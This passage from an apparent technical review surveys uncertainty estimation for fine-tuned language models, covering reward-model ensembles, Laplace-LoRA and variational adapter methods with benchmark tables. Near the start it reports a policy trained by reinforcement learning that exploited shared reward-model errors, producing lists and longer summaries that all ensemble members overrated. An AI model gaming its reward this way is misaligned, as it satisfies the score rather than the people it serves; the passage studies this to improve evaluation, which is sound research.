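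Their data also show how much error models share when they start from the same checkpoint. A reward model that picks the best of 64 summaries tends to overrate its pick. The 3-billion-weight models gave their own picks an average score of 2.88. Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint gave those picks 2.63, and models from other checkpoints gave them 2.35. So the models that shared a checkpoint reproduced a little over half of the gap between a model's own score and the score from differently pre-trained models.

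Different pre-training did not remove all shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model by reinforcement learning to maximize the ensemble's score, its answers drifted toward features that every member overrated:

- On the dialogue task, about half the answers became lists, compared with about 8% of those in the preference data.
- Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post.
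- When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

Disagreement among the ensemble members could not have flagged these answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members extrapolate in the same way. The models in their ensembles also shared an architecture, a text corpus and a set of human preferences. Even models built separately by different companies share some errors.

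### Ensembles of fine-tuned transformers

An ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning can also add almost nothing. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, to label online comments as toxic or not. They scored each method on the demographic group where it was least accurate. One model was right on 42.0% of these comments and an ensemble of four on 41.9%. The ensemble lowered ECE only from 0.353 to 0.349. Both were overconfident, with an average confidence of about 77%, so the four members must have made mostly the same mistakes with similar confidence.

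The result was similar for star ratings of Amazon reviews. For the reviewer at the 10th percentile of accuracy, one model and an ensemble of five both scored 45.3%. Averaged over all reviewers, the ensemble raised accuracy from 65.5% to 65.9% and lowered ECE from 0.067 to 0.058. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that ensembles bring "no benefit" when fine-tuning large transformers, which fits the results for the hardest groups but is slightly too strong for the averages.

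Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members start so close together that they all converge on the same peak of the posterior. This can't be the whole explanation, because their image classifiers also started from a single checkpoint and gained a lot from ensembling. On satellite photographs, accuracy in the worst region rose from 31.0% to 34.2%, and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.27. The number of training steps doesn't explain the difference, since the comment classifier took 84,000 steps and one of the image classifiers took 97,000. The learning rate might, because it was ten times smaller for DistilBERT than for the satellite images, but they did not test this.

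Seligmann and colleagues also warn that the failure may be specific to DistilBERT. Wang and colleagues improved accuracy and calibration with ensembles of adapters on a 13-billion-weight model, and Mühlematter and colleagues did so with ordinary BERT. Both tested on questions that resembled the training questions, while Seligmann and colleagues chose test questions that did not. The comparison is therefore discouraging mainly for unfamiliar inputs, where a warning from the ensemble would be most useful.

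### Does disagreement shrink as models grow?

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, argues that ensemble members agree more as networks get larger, because a large network already behaves like an ensemble. He starts with the case of an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles.

Suppose four models answer a question with two options. Two predict 99/1 and two predict 1/99, so the mutual information is 0.92 bits. If we average each model with one that disagrees with it and treat each pair as a single member, both members predict 50/50 and the mutual information is zero. The total entropy is still one bit, but all of it now counts as aleatoric uncertainty, although the models haven't changed.

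The mutual information of the whole collection is the sum of the disagreement between groups and the average disagreement within them. As the groups grow, their averaged predictions converge, so the disagreement between groups goes to zero. In the notation of the earlier formula, the variance among the averages of groups of M members is (1 − r)s²/M.

Kirsch tested this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. He grouped them into 12 pairs, then 8 groups of three, and so on, up to two groups of 12. On photographs of house numbers, which the classifiers had not seen in training, mutual information fell as the groups grew. It also separated the house numbers from familiar images less reliably, though the drop in AUROC was modest.

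It is less certain whether a single large network behaves this way. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and widened their hidden layers by up to 64 times. As the networks got wider, mutual information fell and accuracy stayed about the same, but the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images improved slightly. Overall disagreement can therefore shrink without becoming a worse warning signal, because inputs can keep their ranking when all the values fall.

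He also tried to recover the ensemble members hidden inside a single network. He extracted ten subnetworks from one of the widest networks by training on/off masks over its weights to fit the training data while differing from each other. The ten subnetworks had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks, but the entropy of their averaged prediction was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the entropy of the original network's prediction. With pre-trained vision models, he treated the predictions for different parts of an image as separate members and calls the results "mixed but promising".

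Kirsch says his results are consistent with the hypothesis but don't prove it, and he tested no language models. Balabanov and Linander's adapters on Mistral-7b produced the pattern he would predict, in which many wrong answers had high entropy but low mutual information. But members that share a base model and its errors would produce the same pattern whatever the model's size, so this result fits both explanations. Separating them would require ensembles of language models of several sizes, with and without shared pre-training.

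### Sparse subnetworks and separate checkpoints

One way to make an ensemble from a single checkpoint more diverse is to fine-tune a different part of it for each member. Kobayashi, Kiyono and colleagues did this with BERT in *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022). They fine-tuned the model, removed the 10% of its weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the rest to their pre-trained values, and repeated this until 30% of the weights were gone. They also added a penalty that shrank a different random subset of the weights for each member, so that each member tended to lose different weights.

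On MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, averaging five ordinary fine-tuned models raised accuracy by 0.86 points, from 83.48% to 84.34%. Averaging five subnetworks raised it by 1.52 points, from 83.53% to 85.05%. Averaging subnetworks found without the random penalty raised it by 1.14 points, even though the sets of weights they kept overlapped by 99%. So keeping different weights explains at most part of the improvement.

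On four other tasks, the method often failed to beat an ordinary ensemble. Averaging usually still helped subnetworks more than ordinary members, but each subnetwork was less accurate, which canceled the benefit. On the film-review task SST-2, averaging raised accuracy from 91.38% to 91.93% for ordinary members and from 91.09% to 91.90% for subnetworks with 20% of the weights removed. Kobayashi and colleagues measured accuracy and diversity but not calibration, so we can't tell from their results whether the extra diversity helps detect errors.

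BERT has only about 110 million weights, and the method would take a lot of compute and storage on a larger model. Every member needs several rounds of fine-tuning, and storing the 70% of weights that remain in a 7-billion-weight model takes about 10 gigabytes per member, compared with about 8 megabytes for a rank-8 adapter. Pruning the base model before training an adapter on it would take less compute and storage, but it would be a different method from the one they tested.

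The evidence for separate pre-training is stronger. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues, 2020) compared the two sources of diversity on 19 image tasks with 1,000 training examples each. A single fine-tuned model averaged 70.6%. An ensemble built from one checkpoint with varied training settings reached 75.6%, and one built from many checkpoints reached 76.8%. Some of those checkpoints came from specialized subsets of the pre-training data, but 15 that differed only in their random seed did nearly as well, at 76.5%. Most of the improvement over a single model therefore required no extra pre-training. The advantage of separate checkpoints grew to 2.2 points on images that differed from the training data.

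Pre-training is by far the most expensive step, but the resulting checkpoints can be reused for many later tasks. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their T5 checkpoints, so other researchers can build ensembles of separately pre-trained models with up to 3 billion weights without repeating the pre-training. Researchers working with much larger models will usually have to combine models from different developers, which differ in far more than their random seeds.

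## Laplace approximations over adapter weights

An ensemble needs several training runs to show how much the weights could vary. A Laplace approximation estimates this from a single finished run by measuring how sharply the posterior falls off around the trained weights. The less a change to a weight reduces the probability of the training data, the more uncertain that weight is.

David MacKay applied the Laplace approximation to neural networks in 1992. Yang and colleagues extended it to adapters with Laplace-LoRA, which is applied after fine-tuning and leaves the training procedure unchanged.

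### From curvature to a Gaussian

Let L(θ) = log p(D | θ) + log p(θ), the log of the numerator in Bayes' rule, and let θ* be the trained weights. A second-order Taylor expansion around θ* gives

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ∇L(θ*)ᵀ(θ − θ*) − ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

where H is the matrix of negative second derivatives of L at θ*, which measures curvature. If θ* is a peak, the gradient there is zero and the middle term disappears. The posterior is proportional to exp(L), so

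p(θ | D) ∝ exp( −½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*) )

The Laplace approximation to the posterior is a Gaussian centered on the trained adapter weights, with covariance H⁻¹. H is the curvature from the data plus λI, and the λI term comes from a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ on every weight. A larger prior precision λ holds the weights closer to zero.

In the earlier one-weight example, the data contribute a curvature of 9 and the prior contributes 1, so the Laplace variance is 1/10, which equals the exact posterior variance. In a network, L is not quadratic, and θ* is usually only near a peak. Yang and colleagues trained without weight decay and evaluated models partway through training, so their θ* was not the exact maximum of L.

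### The curvature of an adapter

The matrix H is far too large to store for 6 million adapter weights, and it can also have negative eigenvalues when θ* is not a true peak, which would imply negative variances. Laplace-LoRA therefore replaces the data's part of H with the Fisher information matrix:

F = Σₙ E_y [ ∇ log p(y | xₙ, θ*) ∇ log p(y | xₙ, θ*)ᵀ ]

The sum runs over the training questions, and the expectation is over answers y drawn from the model's own predictions. A sum of such outer products never has a negative eigenvalue. For a yes-or-no question where the model gives "yes" probability p, the Fisher information about the logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A model that has become nearly certain on its training questions therefore has little measured curvature, and its posterior stays close to the prior.

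The adapter first computes Ax and then multiplies the result by B, so Yang and colleagues treat A and B as two separate linear layers and ignore correlations between them and between other layers. Take one such layer with input vector a, and let g be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to its output. The gradient for its weight matrix is gaᵀ. The outer product of that gradient with itself is (aaᵀ) ⊗ (ggᵀ), where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. Kronecker factoring replaces the average of these products with the product of two averages:

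F ≈ N · E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ]

Here N is the number of observations. The approximation would be exact if inputs and gradients were independent. For a one-dimensional example, suppose one question has a² = 4 and g² = 1, and another has a² = 1 and g² = 4. The true average of a²g² is 4, but the factored estimate is 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25.

Factoring the curvature saves a lot of memory. For a matrix A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, the full curvature has about 1.07 billion entries, while its two factors, which are 8 by 8 and 4,096 by 4,096, have 16.8 million in total. That is still about as many as the frozen weight matrix has, so storing the factors would cancel the memory savings from using an adapter.

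Laplace-LoRA therefore approximates the large factor by KKᵀ, where K has 4,096 rows and 10 columns. The algorithm appends each new input or gradient vector to K as an extra column, then keeps only the 10 strongest components, so it never builds the full matrix. In the discarded directions, the estimated curvature is zero, so the variance stays at the prior value, 1/λ.

### Choosing the prior strength

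The value of λ therefore matters a great deal, and the Laplace approximation provides a way to choose it from the training data alone. Integrating the Gaussian gives an estimate of p(D), the quantity in Bayes' rule that is otherwise so hard to compute:

log p(D) ≈ L(θ*) + (P/2) log 2π − ½ log det H

where P is the number of weights. This is the marginal likelihood, and Laplace-LoRA takes 100 gradient steps on λ to maximize it while holding θ* fixed.

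For a single weight with data curvature c, the terms that depend on λ are

½ log( λ / (c + λ) ) − ½ λθ*²

The first term favors a large λ, and the second favors a small one, more strongly when the trained weight is far from zero. With c = 9, the best λ is about 1 for a trained weight of 0.95 and about 6.5 for a trained weight of 0.3. A researcher who has held-out questions can instead choose the λ that minimizes NLL on them.

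### From uncertain weights to probabilities

The posterior covers weights, but a user needs probabilities for answers. Laplace-LoRA gets them by treating the logits as a linear function of the weights near θ*:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ*) + J(x)(θ − θ*)

J(x) holds the gradient of each option's logit with respect to the adapter weights. A linear function of a Gaussian is Gaussian, so the logits are Gaussian with mean f(x, θ*) and covariance Λ = J H⁻¹ Jᵀ. The method then draws sets of logits from this distribution, applies the softmax to each set and averages the probabilities.

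On a two-option question, only the difference between the logits matters. Suppose it is 2, so ordinary prediction gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.88. If the Laplace variance v of that difference is 4, a standard approximation divides the logit by a correction factor:

p ≈ sigmoid( 2 / √(1 + πv/8) ) = sigmoid( 2 / 1.60 ) ≈ 0.78

This is called the probit approximation, and direct numerical averaging also gives about 0.78. The correction works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each question. Another question with the same logit but a variance of 0.5 would get a probability of 0.86. Laplace can therefore improve how well confidence ranks correct answers above errors on two-option questions, which temperature scaling cannot do.

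With more options, covariances between logits matter. If two logits each have variance 4 and always move together, their difference has variance 0, but ignoring the covariance would give 8. When Yang and colleagues compared prediction methods, sampling with the full covariance was consistently the most accurate, and its NLL was among the best. The probit formula and sampling without covariances were sometimes worse.

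An alternative to linearizing the network is to draw weights from the posterior and run the actual network. Yang and colleagues note that earlier work commonly found this less effective. A tiny adapter suggests one reason. Suppose A and B each consist of one weight, both equal to 1. Raising one by t and lowering the other by t leaves their product unchanged to first order, so the data curvature in that direction is zero and the posterior allows large moves. But the actual product is (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t², which falls to 0.75 at t = 0.5 and to 0 at t = 1. The linearized model leaves out this unintended change.

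### Results on Llama 2

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on six sets of questions, with rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices and the output layer. Winogrande questions ask which of two options fits a sentence, BoolQ asks true-or-false questions about a passage, and questions in the other three sets have four options. The table shows results after 5,000 training steps, with no held-out data and λ set by marginal likelihood.

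| Dataset | Training questions (approx.) | ECE, one adapter | ECE, three adapters | ECE, Laplace | NLL, one adapter | NLL, three adapters | NLL, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande small | 640 | 0.312 | 0.247 | 0.021 | 3.15 | 2.46 | 0.60 |
| ARC-challenge | 1,120 | 0.310 | 0.219 | 0.074 | 3.28 | 2.32 | 0.88 |
| ARC-easy | 2,250 | 0.134 | 0.099 | 0.054 | 1.26 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Winogrande medium | 2,560 | 0.230 | 0.179 | 0.074 | 1.51 | 1.18 | 0.63 |
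| OpenBookQA | 4,960 | 0.161 | 0.133 | 0.064 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ | 9,430 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.021 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Laplace-LoRA changed accuracy by at most one point, and on the smaller datasets it improved calibration far more than an ensemble of three adapters did. But the baseline was easy to improve on. Each step used four questions, so 5,000 training steps covered the small Winogrande set about 31 times, and the resulting model's NLL was much worse than the 0.69 of random guessing between two options. On BoolQ, which training covered only twice, there was little room for improvement.

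Temperature scaling is a stronger baseline than ordinary fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues held out a fifth of the training questions, chose the checkpoint with the best held-out accuracy, and tuned both the temperature and λ on the same questions. Laplace had the lower NLL on all six datasets, by 0.01 to 0.05, and the lower ECE on all but ARC-challenge, where its ECE was 0.075 against 0.046 for temperature scaling. On five datasets, temperature scaling achieved more than four fifths of Laplace's improvement in NLL over ordinary fine-tuning. On OpenBookQA, it achieved a little under half. They measured accuracy, ECE and NLL but not AUROC, so the results don't show whether Laplace's question-by-question correction ranks errors better than temperature scaling does.

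Results were similar on unfamiliar questions. A model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA answered only 37% of law questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.352. Laplace reduced the ECE to 0.247 without held-out data, though the NLL of 1.74 was still worse than guessing uniformly among four options. When tuned on held-out OpenBookQA questions, Laplace and temperature scaling had nearly equal ECEs on law (0.239 and 0.227) and health (0.176 and 0.174). Laplace had a lower ECE on ARC-easy, which resembles the training set (0.031 against 0.063).

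Applying Laplace only to the output layer's adapter took less compute, but it helped much less when λ was chosen by marginal likelihood, because almost all of the uncertainty in the logits came from earlier layers. It was competitive when λ was chosen on held-out data, probably because a wide enough prior on the last layer can produce as much variance as is needed to fit that data.

The curvature calculation added 1% to 5% to memory use during fine-tuning. Running it ten times added about 10% to the training time, so running it once should add about 1%.

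### Where the approximation breaks down

A Laplace approximation fits a single Gaussian around one solution and leaves out any others. In the earlier two-setting example, an approximation centered on θ₁ would give no weight to the separate peak at θ₂, which held 40% of the probability. On a two-option question, the linearized version can only reduce the model's confidence, not change its answer, because the logits vary symmetrically around the original prediction. Ensembles can outvote a wrong member, though less often when the members share a base model.

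The result also depends heavily on how well the method estimates curvature. Yang and colleagues tested a version that keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which ignores all correlations between weights. With λ set by marginal likelihood, accuracy on ARC-challenge fell from 66.3% to 63.2%, and ECE was worse than with ordinary fine-tuning on three of the six datasets. Setting λ on held-out data gave much better results. The damage was clearest on RoBERTa-base, a small older language model, where the diagonal version raised ECE on a paraphrase-recognition task from 0.083 to 0.250, while the Kronecker version lowered it to 0.023.

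Kronecker factors can also make calibration worse. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B, ECE on ARC-easy rose from 0.085 to 0.216, although NLL improved. Accuracy was 89.4%, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.106 of the ECE. The remaining 0.110 or more must come from underconfidence.

Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, found the same problem when they ran Yang and colleagues' code on the newer Qwen2.5-7B:

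| Dataset | ECE, one adapter | ECE, Laplace | NLL, one adapter | NLL, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande small | 0.201 | 0.133 | 1.94 | 0.55 |
| Winogrande medium | 0.161 | 0.048 | 1.20 | 0.44 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.064 | 0.019 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| BoolQ | 0.038 | 0.012 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| ARC-easy | 0.042 | 0.338 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| ARC-challenge | 0.101 | 0.379 | 1.05 | 0.80 |

Laplace improved calibration on four datasets but made it much worse on the two ARC sets. Accuracy on ARC-challenge also fell, from 89.5% to 85.3%. In their 2026 benchmark, Samplawski and colleagues again measured lower accuracy on ARC-challenge with Laplace, at 85.5% against 88.7%.

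The problem came from fitting the posterior to the ARC training sets, not from the ARC questions themselves. When the 2025 study fitted the model and its posterior on OpenBookQA and tested them on ARC, the ECE was only 0.020 on ARC-easy and 0.048 on ARC-challenge. Near-certain training predictions might explain the problem, since they leave little curvature and make the posterior depend on λ, but neither group traced the cause.

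Unlike ordinary inference, prediction also needs gradients. For a question with four options, J holds four gradients of about 6 million numbers each, a manageable 96 megabytes at four bytes per number. Writing open text, however, would involve the logits of the whole vocabulary. With Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, J would take about 770 gigabytes per generated token, so it would have to cover only a few candidate tokens. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues could not run the method on Qwen2.5-32B even for multiple-choice questions. With the model compressed to 8 bits per weight and one question processed at a time, it still needed more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on their graphics processor.

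### Curvature without a fine-tuned adapter

*Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (Jiang and Park, 2026) fits a Laplace-style posterior to a released masked diffusion model without fine-tuning it. Masked diffusion models start from a sequence of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. Each step requires choosing which blanks the model can fill reliably.

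Here the adapters keep their usual starting values, so the center of the posterior is exactly the released model. The data constrain B but contribute no curvature for A, because B starts at zero, so A's uncertainty comes entirely from the prior. In a sampled model B is no longer zero, so the random variation in A also affects the predictions.

Jiang and Park avoid the large J by sampling weights and running the network with each sample. They average the probabilities over a short list of candidate tokens and fill the positions where the averaged prediction has the lowest entropy. They prefer total entropy to mutual information because the sampled models may all make the same uncertain prediction for a position.

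On Dream, a 7-billion-weight diffusion model, they compared this with filling every position whose confidence exceeds a threshold. They also tested a control that ranks positions by the entropy of the original model alone. The table shows results for their best-calibrated settings. The ECE measures how well the confidence of a whole generated answer matches whether it was right.

| Task | Accuracy, threshold | Accuracy, original model's entropy | Accuracy, posterior | ECE, threshold | ECE, original model's entropy | ECE, posterior |
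|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | 57.6% | 57.0% | 56.7% | 0.292 | 0.290 | 0.163 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.9% | 57.3% | 55.1% | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2% | 78.2% | 76.9% | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.065 |
| Sudoku | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.4% | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The posterior clearly improved calibration on programming, including on HumanEval, which reused the posterior fitted on MBPP. On GSM8K and Sudoku it barely improved on the control. The baselines did not include temperature scaling, which might also have reduced the overconfidence on programming. With ten samples, HumanEval took 17 to 22 minutes with one uncertain layer and 29 to 53 minutes with four, compared with 13 minutes for the threshold method. Memory use rose by less than 10%.

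### Curvature against forgetting

The same curvature can also guide fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on a new task often loses older abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) measure the curvature before fine-tuning, on questions that represent the older abilities, and then use the resulting Gaussian as the prior for the new task. The training loss gains a penalty proportional to

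(Δ − μ)ᵀ F (Δ − μ)

where Δ is the adapter's current weights and μ its starting values. Weights that matter for the older questions become expensive to change, while the others can move freely. As in Jiang and Park's method, the curvature for A is zero, so the penalty restrains only B.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K and measured forgetting on three sets of commonsense and science questions, using one batch from each to estimate the curvature. Accuracy on those questions was 60.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 64.9% with the penalty. Accuracy on GSM8K was 24.8% without the penalty and 24.0% with it, a difference smaller than the variation between random seeds.

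At one setting, a plain penalty that treats all weights equally did nearly as well as a weaker curvature penalty. The plain penalty gave 63.3% on the older questions and 24.8% on GSM8K, compared with 63.5% and 25.3% for the curvature penalty. The curvature mattered more when the penalties were strong. With a strong plain penalty, accuracy reached 65.7% on the older questions but fell to 18.4% on GSM8K.

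Sliwa and colleagues found no improvement from Kronecker factors over a simple diagonal, whereas Yang and colleagues found that Kronecker factors gave better calibration. Sliwa and colleagues suggest that this is partly because separate Kronecker factors for A and B reduce to a much simpler structure for the product BA, which treats all its low-rank components alike.

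## Variational, weight-averaged and Markov chain posteriors

Variational methods learn the width of the posterior during training by adjusting a distribution over the weights instead of a single setting, whereas a Laplace approximation estimates that width at one point after training has ended.

### The variational objective

The method starts with a family of distributions q(θ) that is easy to sample from. The usual choice is a Gaussian with its own mean m and variance v for each weight and no correlations. The aim is to bring q as close as possible to the posterior in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The posterior contains p(D), which nobody can compute, but Bayes' rule separates that term from the rest:

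log p(D) = E_q[ log p(D | θ) ] − KL( q(θ) ‖ p(θ) ) + KL( q(θ) ‖ p(θ | D) )

The left side does not depend on q, so any change to q that raises the sum of the first two terms on the right must lower the third by the same amount. The third term is never negative, so that sum is a lower bound on the left side, called the evidence lower bound. The first term is larger when samples from q fit the data, which favors a narrow distribution around a good setting. The second penalizes departure from the prior, which keeps q from collapsing to a point.

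The earlier one-weight example had nine observations and a posterior variance of 0.1. The parts of the bound that depend on v are −9v/2 from the fit and −v/2 + ½ ln v from the divergence. Their sum is largest at v = 0.1, which is the posterior variance, so the variational answer is exact.

Ignoring correlations between weights causes errors. If two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the best uncorrelated Gaussian gives each a variance of only 0.19. A prediction that depends on their sum or their difference then has an estimated variance of 0.38, but the true variance is 3.8 for the sum and 0.2 for the difference.

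Training q by gradient descent requires the gradient of an average over q, which itself changes during training. The reparameterization trick solves this by writing each sampled weight as

θ = m + σε

where σ is the standard deviation and ε is a random draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The randomness no longer depends on anything trainable. If the loss has gradient g at the sampled θ, the gradient for m is g and the gradient for σ is gε. Where the loss curves upward on both sides of m, g and ε tend to have the same sign, so gradient descent shrinks σ. The divergence from the prior pushes it back up.

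### BLoB and ScalaBL

Yibin Wang and colleagues applied this to adapters in 2024 with BLoB, short for Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation. It makes only A random:

W = W₀ + B(M + Ω∘ε)

M contains the means of A's entries, Ω contains their standard deviations, and ∘ is entrywise multiplication. B is not random and starts at zero, so the model is initially identical to the pre-trained one despite the noise in A. If B were random too, the sampled models would differ from the pre-trained one from the first step.

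BLoB needs one extra number for every entry of A. Samplawski and colleagues reduced this to almost nothing with ScalaBL, which inserts r random numbers between the two matrices:

W = W₀ + B diag(s) A

Each of the r numbers in s has a learned mean and variance, so a rank-8 adapter needs 16 extra parameters per layer. Qwen2.5-7B has 57 adapted layers, counting the output layer, for a total of 912 extra parameters.

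ScalaBL and BLoB differ in which inputs their sampled models can disagree on. A rank-8 adapter responds to an input only through eight learned directions, the rows of A. ScalaBL varies how strongly each direction acts but not the directions themselves, so its sampled models agree on any layer input orthogonal to all eight. BLoB adds noise to every entry of A, so its sampled models can disagree on any input.

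Samplawski and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary fine-tuning and an ensemble of three adapters. The table averages their results over the six multiple-choice datasets on which they also tested Laplace-LoRA. Each variational method used ten samples.

| Method | Extra weights, 7B | ECE, 7B | NLL, 7B | Extra weights, 32B | ECE, 32B | NLL, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 0 | 0.101 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.051 | 0.38 |
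| Three adapters | 7.5 million | 0.090 | 0.60 | 19.3 million | 0.041 | 0.26 |
| BLoB | 1.6 million | 0.037 | 0.29 | 5.3 million | 0.040 | 0.25 |
| ScalaBL | 912 | 0.040 | 0.30 | 2,064 | 0.044 | 0.27 |

On the 7-billion-weight model, both variational methods improved calibration far more than the ensemble did. But on the 32-billion-weight model, the ensemble had a lower ECE than either variational method on five of the six datasets, and its accuracy was about 0.8 points higher on average. The larger model was better calibrated to begin with, so there was less miscalibration to correct.

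ScalaBL is almost as good as BLoB with about 1,800 times fewer extra weights, which suggests that fine-grained variances contribute little. This saves little memory overall, because BLoB's 1.6 million extra weights take up about 6.5 megabytes, next to a model of roughly 14 gigabytes. Samplawski and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over sampled models takes as long with ScalaBL as with BLoB.

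### Bayesian-LoRA

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, make both A and B random but control each through a much smaller random matrix U. In their main experiments U is 9 by 9. Learned projections expand it to the full size of the factor, and a little extra noise goes on top:

A = T_r U T_c + noise

The matrices T_r and T_c stay fixed across samples. The method passes U through a normalizing flow, an invertible function that transforms a distribution while keeping its density computable, so that U can have a non-Gaussian distribution. The training objective is the evidence lower bound with one more divergence term, which accounts for the extra noise and has a simple closed form.

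This adds about 0.42 million weights to an adapter that has 4.48 million. Training takes 1.229 times as long as for an ordinary adapter. Prediction takes 1.5 times as long with two samples and 2.8 times as long with four.

Lin and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 7B with the same six datasets. Averaged over them, their figures are:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 75.9% | 0.180 | 1.42 |
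| One adapter, temperature scaling | 75.7% | 0.064 | 0.60 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 77.6% | 0.051 | 0.53 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, four samples | 78.0% | 0.050 | 0.56 |

Temperature scaling accounts for most of the improvement in calibration, but Bayesian-LoRA beat it on four of the six datasets in both ECE and NLL. Bayesian-LoRA also raised accuracy by two points, which temperature scaling cannot do. On the small Winogrande set, Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest ECE of any method, 0.049, but its NLL of 0.79 was worse than the 0.69 of guessing between two options. These two results are hard to reconcile unless the model gave a few wrong answers with near-certain confidence.

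Training also used label smoothing, which replaces a target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one and so reduces overconfidence by itself. Label smoothing probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because a version with almost no randomness, presumably trained the same way, had an ECE of 0.098 on OpenBookQA, the same as an ordinary adapter, while the full method had 0.057. The flow mainly helped accuracy, which fell from 81.6% to 79.0% on OpenBookQA without it, while ECE barely changed.

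Lin and colleagues also tested longer text, unlike most work on adapter posteriors. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they scored the probability that the model gave to whole written solutions. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, NLL fell from 2.17 to 0.51, compared with 1.96 for temperature scaling and 0.81 for a Laplace approximation. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 51.1%. With a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model, NLL fell from 1.10 to 0.72 and accuracy hardly changed. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, NLL fell only slightly, from 1.75 to 1.66.

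### IVON: variances from the optimizer

BLoB and ScalaBL train the variances as extra parameters. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, get them from the optimizer instead. Adam, the standard optimizer for large networks, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and uses it to scale that weight's steps. Their optimizer, IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), keeps a running estimate h of each weight's curvature. It divides the step by h + δ, where δ is the weight decay, and also uses the same number to set the variance:

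v = 1 / ( λ(h + δ) )

Normally λ is the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples and h + δ = 0.1, the variance is 0.01 and the standard deviation 0.1.

At each step, IVON draws one θ from q, computes the gradient g there, and estimates the curvature as

ĥ = g(θ − m) / v

To see why this works, suppose the gradient at the mean m is g₀ and the true curvature is h*. At θ = m + σε, the gradient is g₀ + h*σε. Multiplying by σε and dividing by σ² gives h*ε² + g₀ε/σ, which averages h* because ε² averages 1 and ε averages 0. A single estimate is very noisy, so h changes slowly. At the setting Shen and colleagues recommend, each new estimate has a weight of 0.00005.

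A single estimate can also be negative, and a negative h could make the variance negative. IVON prevents this with a correction. If ρ is the weight on the new estimate, the update is

h ← (1 − ρ)h + ρĥ + ½ρ²(h − ĥ)² / (h + δ)

The update multiplies h + δ by 1 + u + u²/2, where u = ρ(ĥ − h)/(h + δ). This factor is at least ½, so the variance stays positive and can at most double in one step.

Shen and colleagues trained three language models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 49 billion tokens of web text to compare IVON with AdamW, the version of Adam commonly used for language models. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL per token, where lower is better.

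| Weights | AdamW | IVON |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 |

At the largest size, the model trained with IVON gave the right token about 3% more probability on average than the one trained with AdamW. Shen and colleagues took AdamW's settings from earlier work but tuned IVON's on a smaller model, so part of the gap may come from tuning. Averaging over sampled models improved perplexity further, but only with more than eight samples. These results show that a variational method can train a language model from scratch with about as much compute as Adam, which many researchers had doubted. Whether the variances capture epistemic uncertainty remains untested in these experiments.

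The evidence on that comes from image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, IVON had an ECE of 0.008 and an NLL of 0.219, compared with 0.040 and 0.288 for ordinary training. An ensemble of five ordinary networks still had better accuracy and NLL than one IVON posterior. An earlier version of IVON won a 2021 competition that scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior, which the organizers had used a great deal of computation to produce. The winning entry was itself an ensemble of several IVON runs.

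### IVON on adapters

In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) train an adapter with IVON instead of AdamW, a method they call IVON-LoRA. This gives every entry of the adapter matrices A and B a mean and a variance. On one graphics processor, a training step took 167 milliseconds, and the additional work for IVON took 1.5 milliseconds.

After training, they set to zero the 10% of entries in each matrix that have the highest variance. Those entries matter least to the fit and add the most noise to sampled models. Removing them clearly improved calibration and changed accuracy little, while removing entries at random did worse.

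The table shows averages over the same six datasets for Llama 3.2 3B, with five training runs for each method. "Mean only" means the method predicts once, using the learned means without sampling.

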